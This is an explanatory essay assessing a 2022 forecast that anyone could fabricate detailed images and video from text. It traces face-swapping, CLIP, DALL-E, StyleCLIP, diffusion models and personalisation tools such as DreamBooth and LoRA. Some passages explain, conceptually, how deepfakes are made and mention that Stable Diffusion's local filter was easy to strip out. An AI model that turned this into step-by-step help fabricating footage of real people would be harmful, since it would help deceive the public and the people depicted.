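# Fabricating images and video from a written description: will anyone be able to do it in fine detail?

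## The prediction, and what would make it true

Synthetic media are images, video or sound that a computer has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means them to deceive. Film studios have produced them for decades with large teams and specialised software. A more recent method starts from a prompt, a user's written description or instruction to a generating model. A text-to-image model turns the prompt into a picture, and a text-to-video model turns it into a clip. A synthetic picture or clip is a fabrication if somebody makes it to pass as a record of something that did not happen. For example, a picture of a dragon over a castle is synthetic, but fake footage of a minister taking a bribe is also a fabrication.

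*Deep Learning and Synthetic Media*, by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, appeared as a preprint in May 2022 and in the journal *Synthese* that June. It is mainly about whether the products of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples) fit the older categories of audiovisual media. Millière also predicted that further progress would plausibly let "anyone" make or alter any kind of audiovisual media in "very fine detail", "simply from natural language descriptions". The paper gives no date for this beyond "eventually".

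### The argument

Millière argues that a convincing fake had always taken skill, technical competence, computing power and time, and that deep learning was reducing all four. Developers train a network once, at length, and afterwards each new picture requires little from the user. Using language removes most of the remaining difficulty, because even a simple editing program has masks, sliders and settings to learn, whereas anyone who can write already knows how to describe a scene. Two recent systems, DALL-E and StyleCLIP, gave the idea some support. DALL-E drew pictures from sentences, and StyleCLIP edited images to match a phrase.

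The claim about cost was the safer half of Millière's forecast. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) had already noted in *DeepFaceLab*, a paper on face-swapping software, that phone apps such as ZAO and FaceApp let the general public make fake images and videos without effort. But these apps gave users a fixed menu of effects, and a tool can become cheaper and easier to use without being able to make exactly what its user describes. The forecast requires both low cost and that precision, and Millière based the prediction of precision on a couple of early systems and an extrapolation.

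### Recorded, partly synthetic, wholly synthetic

Millière sorts media by how they are made. Recorded media, which Millière calls "archival", capture real sounds or scenes with a sensor such as a camera or microphone. Partly synthetic media are recordings that a computer has partly changed, for instance by replacing a face. Wholly synthetic media contain no recording of the scene. The forecast covers both synthetic kinds, since it includes altering media as well as making them.

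The step from partly to wholly synthetic media matters because a forger who can only alter footage must first find some. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), describes the arrival of text-to-video models as a move from "evidence tampering" to "event fabrication". In *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis*, Luo, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what the forger gains. They sort news videos, much as Millière sorts media, into real footage, "cheap fakes" that splice, relabel or face-swap existing footage, and "pure synthesis" from a prompt. They used a text-to-video model to generate one new clip for each of 1,687 real news videos and 1,631 cheap fakes. Then they scored how far each video's pictures diverged from its accompanying text, with a lower score meaning a closer fit. Real news averaged 0.056, cheap fakes 0.060, and clips generated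 to illustrate the cheap fakes' stories 0.057.

Those gaps are small, and the score depends on how another model interprets words and pictures. The order is still what one would expect, because footage of one event never quite fits the story of another, while a generated clip doesn't come from an earlier event that could conflict with its story. The distribution of scores for cheap fakes was also more than twice as far from that of real news as the distribution for generated clips was.

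Some videos don't fit neatly into any of the three classes. Luo, Lan and colleagues found a few in which someone had spliced generated segments into authentic material, and these fit neither of their fake categories. Millière's main thesis is that deep learning will "challenge traditional taxonomical distinctions" of this kind. For example, if a user gives a model a prompt and a photo of a real woman, the resulting clip contains no footage, but her face in it derives from a recording.

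### What a convincing fake took before

For most of the history of digital effects, making a believable artificial human took a studio. Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the company behind the *Star Wars* effects, spent 18 months recreating the late actor Peter Cushing for *Rogue One*, according to No Film School's *How ILM Brought Grand Moff Tarkin Back From the Dead* (2017). The actor Guy Henry played the part on set wearing capture equipment on his head, and ILM then replaced his appearance with Cushing's. Gizmodo Australia, reporting a *New York Times* interview, quoted ILM's John Knoll calling the process "extremely labour-intensive and expensive". Knoll could not imagine anybody doing it "in a casual manner", though Millière would forecast nearly the opposite a few years later.

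*The Irishman* (2019) took more work. To make three actors in their seventies look decades younger, ILM filmed them with a rig of one ordinary and two infrared cameras. Its software built a three-dimensional double of each actor, frame by frame, and transferred the performance to a younger model that artists had sculpted by hand. Robertson (2019), in *Face-Lift*, counts nine months of post-production on 1,750 shots, after four years of development. More than 500 ILM artists worked on the film, Below the Line reported. If all of them had stayed for the full nine months, each shot would have taken one person about two and a half months, though the true figure is surely lower. Some of the work was needed because Scorsese and the cast ruled out the usual face markers and helmet cameras, so ILM had to invent a way of working without them, according to the studio's own account, *The Irishman*.

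The face swap, the original "deepfake" method, let one person with a graphics card do something similar. It replaces one person's face with another's in existing footage. According to the survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), people first did this by hand in programs such as Photoshop. Petrov, Gao and their co-authors describe the deep-learning version used in DeepFaceLab, free software that dominated the field when they wrote.

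Face swapping starts with extraction. The user supplies two videos, one of the person whose face will be used and the other the footage it will be added to. The software finds the face in every frame, locates landmarks on it, and rotates and scales it to a standard position. It can also draw a mask that leaves out any hair, fingers or glasses covering the face.

Training comes next. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Call the person in the footage A and the wanted face B. The method trains two autoencoders at once, with a single shared encoder $E$ but a separate decoder for each person, $D_A$ and $D_B$, until

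$$D_A(E(x_A)) \approx x_A \quad \text{and} \quad D_B(E(x_B)) \approx x_B$$

for face images $x_A$ and $x_B$. *OGAN* (2020), a paper on ways to disrupt such swaps, gives the error that training reduces as $\|(\hat{x} - y) \odot m\|_1$: the pixel-by-pixel difference between the rebuilt face $\hat{x}$ and the true face $y$, counted only inside the mask $m$. Because one encoder has to serve both people, its code comes to hold what their faces share, such as pose and expression, and each decoder fills in the looks of its own person. To make the swap, the software runs a frame of A through the encoder and then through the wrong decoder. The output, $D_B(E(x_A))$, is B's face wearing A's expression. The two people need never have pulled the same face in the training videos.

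The last stage, conversion, puts the new face back into the frame. The software reverses the earlier rotation and scaling, matches the skin colour to the surroundings and blends the edges. It then sharpens the result, since generated faces tend to lose moles and wrinkles.

The DeepFaceLab paper describes software that works rather like a point-and-shoot camera and runs on a machine with 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. One of its co-authors, the Belgian effects artist Chris Umé, gave a different impression after his face swaps of Tom Cruise drew more than 11 million views on TikTok. Kahn (2021), in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos says the technology should*, reports that Umé trained the model on 13,000 images of Cruise and refined it on another 5,000 to 6,000, which took about two months. Each short clip then needed two or three days, plus 24 hours of touching up frame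 by frame. fxguide's *Fake Tom Cruise* puts the work at 15 to 20 hours a clip and describes the process as "anything but a one-button-press solution". Umé also relied on Miles Fisher, an impersonator who already looked like Cruise and could do the voice; at some moments the viewer is watching Fisher himself. "Normal consumers cannot do what I did," Umé told Kahn. An artist has some interest in stressing the difficulty of his craft, but the hours and image counts are specific, and they are for a convincing result rather than the working one the software paper describes.

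Much of that labour is no longer needed. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a face-swapping system that takes the new identity from a source image, without months of training for each face. It processes 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes. The costs fell here as Millière expected, but language played no part, since the system takes no prompt. The user also still needs footage of somebody else to put the face on.

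### Four tests

The forecast combines several claims, which can be separated into four tests of realism, control, range and access. A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. *The Irishman* was realistic and highly detailed, but only a major studio could have made it. Anyone with a phone could use ZAO, but it could do very little. For the forecast to be true, one person must be able to get all four qualities at once.

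A fabricated image or video is realistic if viewers take it for a recording. Gazis and colleagues similarly require a deepfake to be plausible enough "to create a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". Whether it succeeds depends on who is looking. Experts and fans ranked the Cruise clips among the most believable yet, and online commentators noted that some detection software had missed them, but forensic analysts who examined the clips by hand still found telltale signs. Ordinary viewers are the fairest standard for a claim about what anyone can make, though experts and detectors are a harder test.

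The test of control is whether the details come out as described, and this is where "very fine detail" matters. Umé had control because he could repair any frame. When the eyes pointed the wrong way, he moved them. Someone who works by prompt can only change the wording or try again. Each attempt at a shot is a take, which the user keeps or discards, and the fewer takes the user needs, the more control the model offers. A model that gets the scene right once in twenty takes offers less control than one that gets it right the first time, even if their best takes look identical.

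To produce "any kind" of media, a tool must be able to make any scene, person, voice or sound. Face swapping does badly on this test because it changes only one region of an existing video. Umé said he could not have made such a realistic swap of someone with far fewer public images than Cruise, and Fisher imitated Cruise's voice for the clips.

The word "anyone" makes this a question of access, meaning whether a person without skill, money or permission can do it. Millière's argument covers skill and money. Permission is a separate obstacle, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a prompt. When Luo and colleagues generated their fake news clips, requests for disasters and other sensitive events were often refused, and the researchers had to rework the prompts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without going through the company,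 but they need suitable hardware.

None of the tests has a deadline. A forecast that something will happen "eventually" can't be proved wrong by delay, so the evidence can only show how much progress there has been on each test. Millière was slightly more specific about realistic video, expecting it in the "short to medium term".

The last ambiguity is in the phrase "simply from natural language descriptions". On a strict reading, the user supplies only words. On a loose reading, the user may add reference inputs (a photo, clip or recording) to specify a face, voice, place or movement. The strict reading is closer to Millière's wording, but it has a limit that better models will not remove. A prompt can name a film star because the training data contained many pictures of the star, but no description of ordinary length distinguishes a neighbour's face from all the others that fit it. On either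 reading, a user who wants to alter an existing video has to supply the video.

The loose reading makes little difference to a forger, since anyone with a phone can attach a photo, and someone who wants to fake a particular neighbour can usually find one. But it weakens the claim about language, because part of the fine detail then comes from the photo and not from the description.

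## 2019 to 2021: the first images and edits made from sentences

By 2019 a person could change what a filmed speaker said by typing, although they typed the speaker's words and not a description of the video. The software in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (Fried, Tewari and colleagues, 2019) takes a recording of someone talking to the camera, along with its transcript. When the user deletes, moves or adds words in the transcript, the software alters the video so that the speaker's mouth matches the new text.

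### Editing a speaker's words

The software first works out when each phoneme (a unit of speech sound) occurs in the recording. It also fits a 3D head model to every frame, using 257 numbers to describe the head's shape, colouring, expression and position and the light falling on it. When the user adds a word, the software searches the recording for moments when the mouth made similar shapes. To make an actress say "fox", for example, it joined parts of "viper" and "ox". Cutting directly between those moments would make her head jump, so at each join the software blends the numbers that describe her expression over 67 milliseconds. It then draws the lower half of the face from the head model, and a neural network turns this crude drawing into an image that looks filmed.

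The method's best results needed about an hour of video. The network had to learn each speaker separately, and training took 42 hours. Finding the mouth shapes for a new phrase in an hour of speech took between ten minutes and two hours. The finished video was silent. The team could add a synthetic voice, but in their examples of new words in the speaker's own voice, the speaker had recorded those words unless they noted otherwise.

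Fried and colleagues then showed clips to 138 people over the web and asked whether each one looked real. Viewers said yes 59.6% of the time for the edited clips, and 80.6% and 82.2% of the time for two sets of genuine ones. They knew that the study was about video editing, which probably explains why they doubted nearly a fifth of the genuine footage. Someone who came across one edited clip online might well have been easier to fool.

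*Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (Yao, Fried and colleagues, 2020) presented a system that needs less footage, only two or three minutes of the speaker, and produces each edit in about 40 seconds. But the range of possible edits was still very narrow. The user could choose the exact words, and in the newer system gestures too, but could not ask for a different room. In the 2019 system, even a hand passing in front of the mouth spoiled the picture.

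### A common measure for words and pictures

To edit a picture of a room from a written description, software needs a way to judge whether the picture fits the words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced a model that does this, called CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a single shared space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how well the picture and the text match. The team trained both networks on 400 million pictures that they had collected from the internet along with their accompanying text. At each step the networks received a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ texts,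 and had to work out which belonged together. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between picture $i$ and text $j$, the error for picture $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a number, adjusted during training, that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The error is small when the picture lies much closer to its own text than to any of the others. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each text to all the pictures. With $N$ set at 32,768, every picture had to be told apart from its neighbours by more than 32,000 wrong captions.

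The team first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise objects roughly twelve times more slowly than one trained to match photos with captions, because people write all sorts of things beside a photo and the exact wording is very hard to guess. CLIP therefore learned by matching. It could sort the photos in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, by comparing each one with the names of the categories. Without using any of ImageNet's labelled photos for training, it was as accurate as ResNet-50, an older classifier that had learned from 1.28 million of them. Researchers call this "zero-shot" performance, meaning that a model does a task without having trained on examples of it.

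CLIP only scores how well a picture and a text match. It cannot generate images or write captions, although Millière credits it with captioning in *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media*. OpenAI released the trained model, so anyone could use its scores to steer a model that generates images.

### DALL-E: drawing as a kind of writing

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) described DALL-E, OpenAI's own image model. DALL-E used a transformer, the same type of network as language models, and made pictures the way those models write text, by predicting each piece from everything before it.

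The main obstacle was the size of a picture. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, too many to predict one at a time with the memory available. A network that predicts pixels also tends to capture fine texture at the expense of the shapes that make an object recognisable. The team therefore trained an autoencoder to compress each image into a grid of 32 by 32 codes. Each code is one of 8,192 possibilities, like a word from a fixed vocabulary of picture parts. This makes the sequence that the transformer must handle 192 times shorter. Rebuilding the picture from its codes keeps the main features but can lose details such as a cat's fur, the writing on a shop front or thin lines in an illustration.

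Next came the transformer, which has 12 billion parameters and learned from 250 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each pair it received the caption, in up to 256 pieces, followed by the 1,024 codes of the picture, all as one sequence. It learned to predict every item from the ones before it. For a caption $y$ and codes $z_1, \dots, z_{1024}$, the probability of a whole picture is then

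$$p(z \mid y) = \prod_{i=1}^{1024} p(z_i \mid y, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

To make a new image, the model generates codes one at a time, each based on the caption and the codes before it, until the grid is full. The second half of the autoencoder then turns the grid into pixels.

The model picks each code at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same caption gives a different picture every time. Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 candidates for each caption and showed only the one that CLIP rated the best match. Quality scores rose steadily up to about 32 candidates and only slowly after that. Some of the pictures' apparent faithfulness to their captions came from this selection, and a user without it would have seen weaker results.

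The team tested DALL-E zero-shot on MS-COCO, a set of everyday photos with captions. They compared it with DF-GAN, a 2020 model that had trained on that dataset and had the best published scores there. Each model generated one picture for each of 1,000 captions, and five paid workers compared each pair. The majority judged DALL-E's picture more realistic 90.0% of the time and a better match for the caption 93.3% of the time. About a fifth of the dataset's test photos had ended up in DALL-E's training data without their captions, but leaving those photos out of the test made no significant difference to its automatic scores. DALL-E's margin over DF-GAN was large, but the workers were not asked whether they would have taken either model's picture for a photograph.

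The Fréchet Inception Distance is an automatic measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. On MS-COCO, DALL-E came within two points of the best earlier model. When the researchers slightly blurred both the real and the generated images, it led by about six. So its overall composition was good but its fine detail was poor, as one would expect from a model that discards detail before it generates an image. On a specialised set of bird photos, it trailed the leading model by nearly 40 points.

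DALL-E also did not reliably attach each description in a caption to the right thing. Asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put both animals in sweaters, and sometimes drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. A forger needs to control such details, since a fake is useless if the wrong person holds the envelope. But DALL-E could combine ideas that presumably never appeared together in its training data, such as a tapir made of accordion, and it could sometimes write a given word on a neon sign.

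DALL-E could also make a limited kind of edit from a written description. The researchers gave it the codes for the top part of a picture, showing a photo of a cat, and a caption that asked for the exact same cat as a sketch on the bottom. DALL-E filled in the rest with a sketch of a similar but not identical cat. The team had not planned for this or changed the training to encourage it, and the results were unreliable.

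### StyleCLIP: changing a photographed face with a phrase

*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) made much more realistic edits by giving up most of DALL-E's range of subjects. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator that learns one category of picture, such as faces or cars, by competing with a second network that tries to tell its output from real photos. StyleGAN produces each image from a code, and nearby codes give similar images. To edit a real photo, the software first finds a code that makes StyleGAN reproduce it closely. Then it looks for a nearby code whose image CLIP scores as a better match for the user's phrase.

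In the simplest version of the method, the software searches for the code $w$ that minimises

$$D_{\text{CLIP}}(G(w), t) + \lambda_{L2}\,\|w - w_s\|_2 + \lambda_{ID}\,\mathcal{L}_{ID}(w)$$

Here $G(w)$ is the image that StyleGAN makes from the code $w$, $t$ is the phrase, and $D_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the distance between the image and the phrase in CLIP's shared space. The middle term penalises moving too far from the starting code $w_s$. The last term uses a face-recognition network to penalise turning the subject into somebody else. Without these two penalties, the search could satisfy the phrase "blonde" by producing any blonde person. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each penalty, and the right weights depend on the edit. If the aim is to make a face look like Beyoncé, for instance, the identity penalty has to be low.

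This search took 98 seconds per edit on a single consumer graphics card and was sensitive to its settings, so Patashnik and colleagues built two faster versions. One trains a small network on a single phrase for 10 to 12 hours and can then apply that phrase to any face in 75 milliseconds. The other needs four hours of preparation, done once, and can then apply new phrases in 72 milliseconds each by converting every phrase into a fixed direction in which to shift the code. The network was better at complicated targets such as "Trump", for which the fixed direction produced blond hair and a squint but not his likeness, though it failed at simple ones such as "without wrinkles", which the fixed direction handled better.

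This took little enough computing for a hobbyist to run, whereas DALL-E's parameters alone took up about 24 gigabytes of memory. The fixed-direction version has one setting for the strength of an edit and another for how strictly to limit changes to related features. With the second setting high, "grey hair" changes only the hair. If the user lowers it, the face gains wrinkles too. A phrase was enough to name the change, but the user still had to adjust numbers to get the intended result, as with the sliders in ordinary editing software.

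Patashnik and colleagues also note that a picture has far more features than a sentence can cover, and that one sentence fits many different pictures. The method was limited to the generator's own category, so a model of faces could only make faces. Large changes were difficult even within a category. The software turned tigers into lions easily but did much less well at turning them into wolves.

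### StyleGAN-V: animating an edited picture

*Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* cites *StyleGAN-V* (Skorokhodov, Tulyakov and Elhoseiny, 2021) as evidence that prompts could manipulate video. *StyleGAN-V* extended StyleGAN from still images to video. The model uses one fixed code for a video's content and a series of codes for its motion. From these it can compute the frame at any moment directly, without generating the earlier frames first, so errors do not build up as the video gets longer and a clip can be any length. Training used only three frames from each clip at a time and took about 5% more compute than training the still-image StyleGAN.

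The text editing worked almost exactly as in StyleCLIP. The researchers took a photo, or the first frame of a generated video, and found its code. They shifted the code to fit a phrase, and the model then generated motion for the result. The phrase therefore controlled how the subject looked but not what it did, and Skorokhodov and colleagues left the editing of motion for future work. They also did not edit existing footage, since they always started from a single frame. Millière's description of this as "the manipulation of videos through simple text prompts" is therefore generous, and this work was the only example of prompted video in that part of the argument.

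The model's range was also small. Skorokhodov and colleagues trained a separate version for each kind of video, including talking faces, time-lapse skies, and people doing sports and other activities. They measured quality with the Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of the image score above. The score was 47 for faces, 80 for skies and 1,431 for human activities. Scores on different datasets are only roughly comparable, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference in quality. Even on faces and skies, which move in limited, predictable ways, the model sometimes repeated motions or struggled when something new had to come into view.

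Other researchers had begun working on the harder problem of making a video of any scene from a description. The *'video generation' directory*, a bibliography on the website of the writer Gwern, lists two such papers from 2021, GODIVA and NÜWA. At the end of that year, a user could get a small, slightly blurry picture of an imaginary scene or a fairly realistic edit of a face from a written description, but no system combined that range of subjects with that realism, in images or video.

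### What forecasters expected

Metaculus' *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019) is a question on a public forecasting site that combines its users' probabilities. It opened in September 2019 and closed on 31 December 2021, after 74 people had made forecasts. The median of the combined forecast was 29 January 2023, and its middle half ran from June 2022 to December 2023. It gave a 1.7% chance that such a video would not appear until after August 2031.

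The question requires a realistic video that lasts two minutes and has a resolution of at least 256 by 256 pixels. It does not require a prompt, so its outcome is some evidence about realism but almost none about control. As of August 2025, Metaculus still listed it as waiting to be resolved, and when a model met the conditions depends heavily on what counts as "realistic".

On the loosest reading, the forecast event happened in December 2021, the month forecasting closed, which would make the forecasters about a year too pessimistic. StyleGAN-V could make hour-long videos at 256 by 256 pixels, which Skorokhodov and colleagues described as plausible, though with limited variety of motion. But an hour of sky or of one talking head, with movements that sometimes repeat, is a poor match for what most people would mean by a realistic video.

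A stricter reading would demand two continuous minutes of any scene the user wants. No public model could do that in January 2023, or for at least a year afterwards, so on this reading the median was too early. Commercial tools kept to short clips for much longer. According to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, a scene made to order under a partnership between Disney and OpenAI might last only 20 seconds. A company can choose such a limit to save money, so it does not show that longer videos were impossible. No date clearly satisfies the stricter reading, which may be part of why the question stayed open.

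Hao Li, a computer-graphics researcher who worked on digital faces, made a much bolder forecast. Press reports in 2019 said Li expected perfect deepfakes within six to twelve months. The forecast was about altering footage of people, where the technology was most advanced, and did not involve written descriptions. It was still too early, because in 2021 Chris Umé's Tom Cruise clips took months of specialist work and forensic analysts could find flaws in them. The forecast missed by perhaps a year if Li meant that a specialist would soon be able to fool most viewers, but the Cruise clips are evidence against it if Li meant that anybody could.

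## 2022 and 2023: diffusion models put photorealistic images in public hands

At the end of 2021 a user could have DALL-E's range of subjects or StyleCLIP's realism, but not both. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, combined the two within months. They included OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. In March 2023 many people online mistook an image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket for a real photo. A Chicago construction worker had made it with Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

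### How a diffusion model works

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a picture $x$, generate random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$z = \alpha x + \sigma \epsilon, \qquad \alpha^2 + \sigma^2 = 1$$

When $\sigma$ is small, the picture looks slightly grainy, and when $\sigma$ is close to 1, almost none of the picture remains. The network receives $z$ and the noise level and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the real $\epsilon$, averaged over many pictures and noise levels. A good prediction of the noise also gives a good estimate of the picture, because $x = (z - \sigma\epsilon)/\alpha$.

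To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the software uses that prediction to estimate the finished picture. The first estimate is blurry because many different pictures could match the same noise. The software therefore adjusts the noisy image only slightly towards the estimate, then repeats the prediction at a slightly lower noise level. A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, unlike the original DALL-E, which could not change a piece of the picture once it had chosen it.

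All that repetition took a lot of computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, gave a range of 25 to 1,000 steps. They noted that training the most powerful diffusion models often took hundreds of days on a single data-centre graphics card. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days, or nearly nine seconds each, on a card that few people had at home. Much of this computing went on detail that nobody can see, because the network processed every pixel at every step.

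They solved this by running diffusion on compressed pictures. They first trained an autoencoder to compress each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The diffusion model then learned to remove noise from latents, and the autoencoder turned the finished latent into pixels once, at the end. Diffusion handles large grids better than DALL-E's transformer did, so Rombach and colleagues could compress pictures less and lose less detail.

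Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, represented a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, as a latent of 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The model had about a billion parameters, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion, and could make a picture in seconds on a home graphics card with about 10 gigabytes of memory.

The prompt enters through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text network, which in the first Stable Diffusion was CLIP's, converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. At several points, the diffusion model compares each patch of the picture with these lists and adds information from the words that match best. Cross-attention itself does not tie an adjective to its noun, so if the text network's output does not link "red" to the sphere and "blue" to the cube, a patch of the sphere can easily pick up the wrong colour.

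### Guidance

A diffusion model that simply learns from captioned pictures tends to follow a prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to strengthen the prompt's effect. During training they removed the label from some of the pictures at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. During generation the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. The usual form of the formula, as in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), is

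$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

where $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the prediction without the prompt, $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with it, and $w$ is the guidance setting. (Ho and Salimans wrote the same formula with a $w$ that is lower by one.) At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w = 1$ the software uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt.

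Suppose that, partway through, $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.6 and one number in the noisy latent is 0.5. The network predicts noise of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. At $w = 7.5$, a common default for Stable Diffusion, the guided prediction is

$$0.10 + 7.5 \times (0.14 - 0.10) = 0.40$$

The estimate of the clean number, $(z - \sigma\hat{\epsilon})/\alpha$, would have been 0.55 with no prompt and 0.52 with a prompt but no guidance. With guidance it is 0.325, so the prompt moves the estimate 7.5 times as far as it would without guidance.

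Higher settings make individual pictures clearer and closer to the description, but also more alike. The reduced variety would matter to an artist looking for ideas, but wouldn't matter much to somebody who wants one convincing fake.

### Who could use the models

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted users from a waiting list. It ran the model on its own servers and blocked attempts to depict public figures. Google announced Imagen in May but released neither the model nor a public demo. The blogger Scott Alexander needed Google's permission to have five prompts run on Imagen, according to his post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not draw people. Even after Alexander replaced the humans in his prompts with robots, its safety system flagged a surprising number of them.

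Stability AI, a London start-up, published Stable Diffusion's parameters on 22 August 2022, five weeks before OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2. The release came with a filter that blacked out sexual images and a licence that forbade harmful uses, including disinformation. But the filter ran on the user's own computer as a separate step after the model had made the picture, so a user could remove it with a small change to the code. Stability AI could not see what people typed, refuse a request or close anybody's account.

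Stability AI could not recall Stable Diffusion either. In November 2022 it released a second version, trained on data filtered to remove explicit pictures, and users who preferred the first version kept it. The company still controlled its own online service and the training data for later versions. By October 2023 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 4,000 text-to-image models and related projects, according to *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). Most of the popular ones used Stable Diffusion's design.

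### Adding a face, an instruction or a pose

Anyone who can download a model can also modify it, and between August 2022 and February 2023 researchers and hobbyists added several kinds of control that a prompt alone did not give.

DreamBooth, by researchers at Google and Boston University, teaches a model a particular person, pet or object from three to five photos. The user picks a rare string of letters as a name and continues the model's training on the photos, with a caption such as "a photo of [name] dog". This alone might make the model draw every dog like that one, so the training also includes pictures of ordinary dogs that the model generated beforehand. Afterwards the user can put the name in any prompt to show that dog, or a neighbour whose photos were used the same way, on a beach or in an oil painting.

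DreamBooth changes the whole network, so each new subject produces another file of several gigabytes. LoRA, which Microsoft researchers had invented in 2021 for language models, makes the file much smaller. It leaves each large table of parameters $W$ as it was and learns only a correction, the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 768 by 768 table has 589,824 parameters. With $B$ and $A$ only four numbers wide, the correction needs 6,144. By the end of 2022, hobbyists were applying LoRA to Stable Diffusion, and a person's likeness could be stored in a file of a few megabytes that others could download and add to their own copy of the model.

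InstructPix2Pix, from the University of California, Berkeley, edits an existing picture according to an instruction such as "make it snow". Few photos come with an edited version and a sentence describing the change, so the team generated its own training data. They wrote 700 text examples by hand, each with a caption, an instruction and a caption for the edited picture, and used them to train the language model GPT-3 to write more. Stable Diffusion then generated the two pictures for each example, using a technique that kept them alike apart from the change. This gave more than 450,000 examples. The trained model could edit a real photo in seconds with no further training. As with StyleCLIP, users still had numbers to adjust, one for how closely the result followed the instruction and one for how closely it matched the original. The model was poor at counting objects and at moving them to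 a stated place.

ControlNet, from Stanford University, lets the user fix an image's pose or layout by supplying a control image, such as a stick figure, an outline or a map of how far away each part of the scene is. The method freezes the original network and trains a copy of part of it to process the control image. The copy joins the original through connections whose weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect and cannot damage the model's existing abilities.

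DreamBooth and LoRA need photos of the subject, and ControlNet needs a picture of the layout, although software can extract one from any suitable photo. InstructPix2Pix needs only a sentence and the picture to be altered, which anyone editing an image has to supply. It is therefore the only one of these methods that meets the strict reading of Millière's forecast, but it was the least precise at placing things, and in 2023 fine detail still came mostly from pictures.

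### Can the models put the right things together?

Users soon noticed that the 2022 models muddled simple arrangements of objects. Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. Most of the shapes and colours appeared, but in the wrong combinations. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, asked for a red cat on top of a blue dog, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the four pictures contained a blue dog or a flying pig, and only one of the cats was red. The models lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to build a whole from parts in the stated relations.

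The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regarded such failures as fundamental. In his 2022 essay *Horse Rides Astronaut*, he described how the models struggled when a prompt reversed the usual roles of horse and rider. He argued that a system can learn which things usually appear together without understanding how a sentence relates them, and that making it larger would not give it that understanding. Alexander thought that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" the failures. A reader of his, posting as Vitor, replied that truly solving the problem was probably as hard as building general human-level intelligence.

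Alexander and Vitor bet $100 on it in June 2022. Their five prompts each named a style and a scene:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man who is in a factory and looks at a cat in a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut who is in space and holds a fox with lipstick on
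5. Pixel art: a farmer who stands in a cathedral and holds a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best model available and generate ten pictures. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct "in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

These terms were generous to Alexander. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten. It then has a 65% chance of at least one correct picture in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts. Alexander could therefore win the bet with a model that failed nine times out of ten, which would be poor control by this forecast's standard.

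Alexander declared victory after three months, based on Imagen's pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Surge AI asked ten of its workers to check the pictures. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, and they split evenly over the best llama, whose "bell" looked more like a globe. None thought the robot holding the ball looked like a farmer, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

| Pictures from | Model | Prompts judged correct, of 5 | Judge |
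|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

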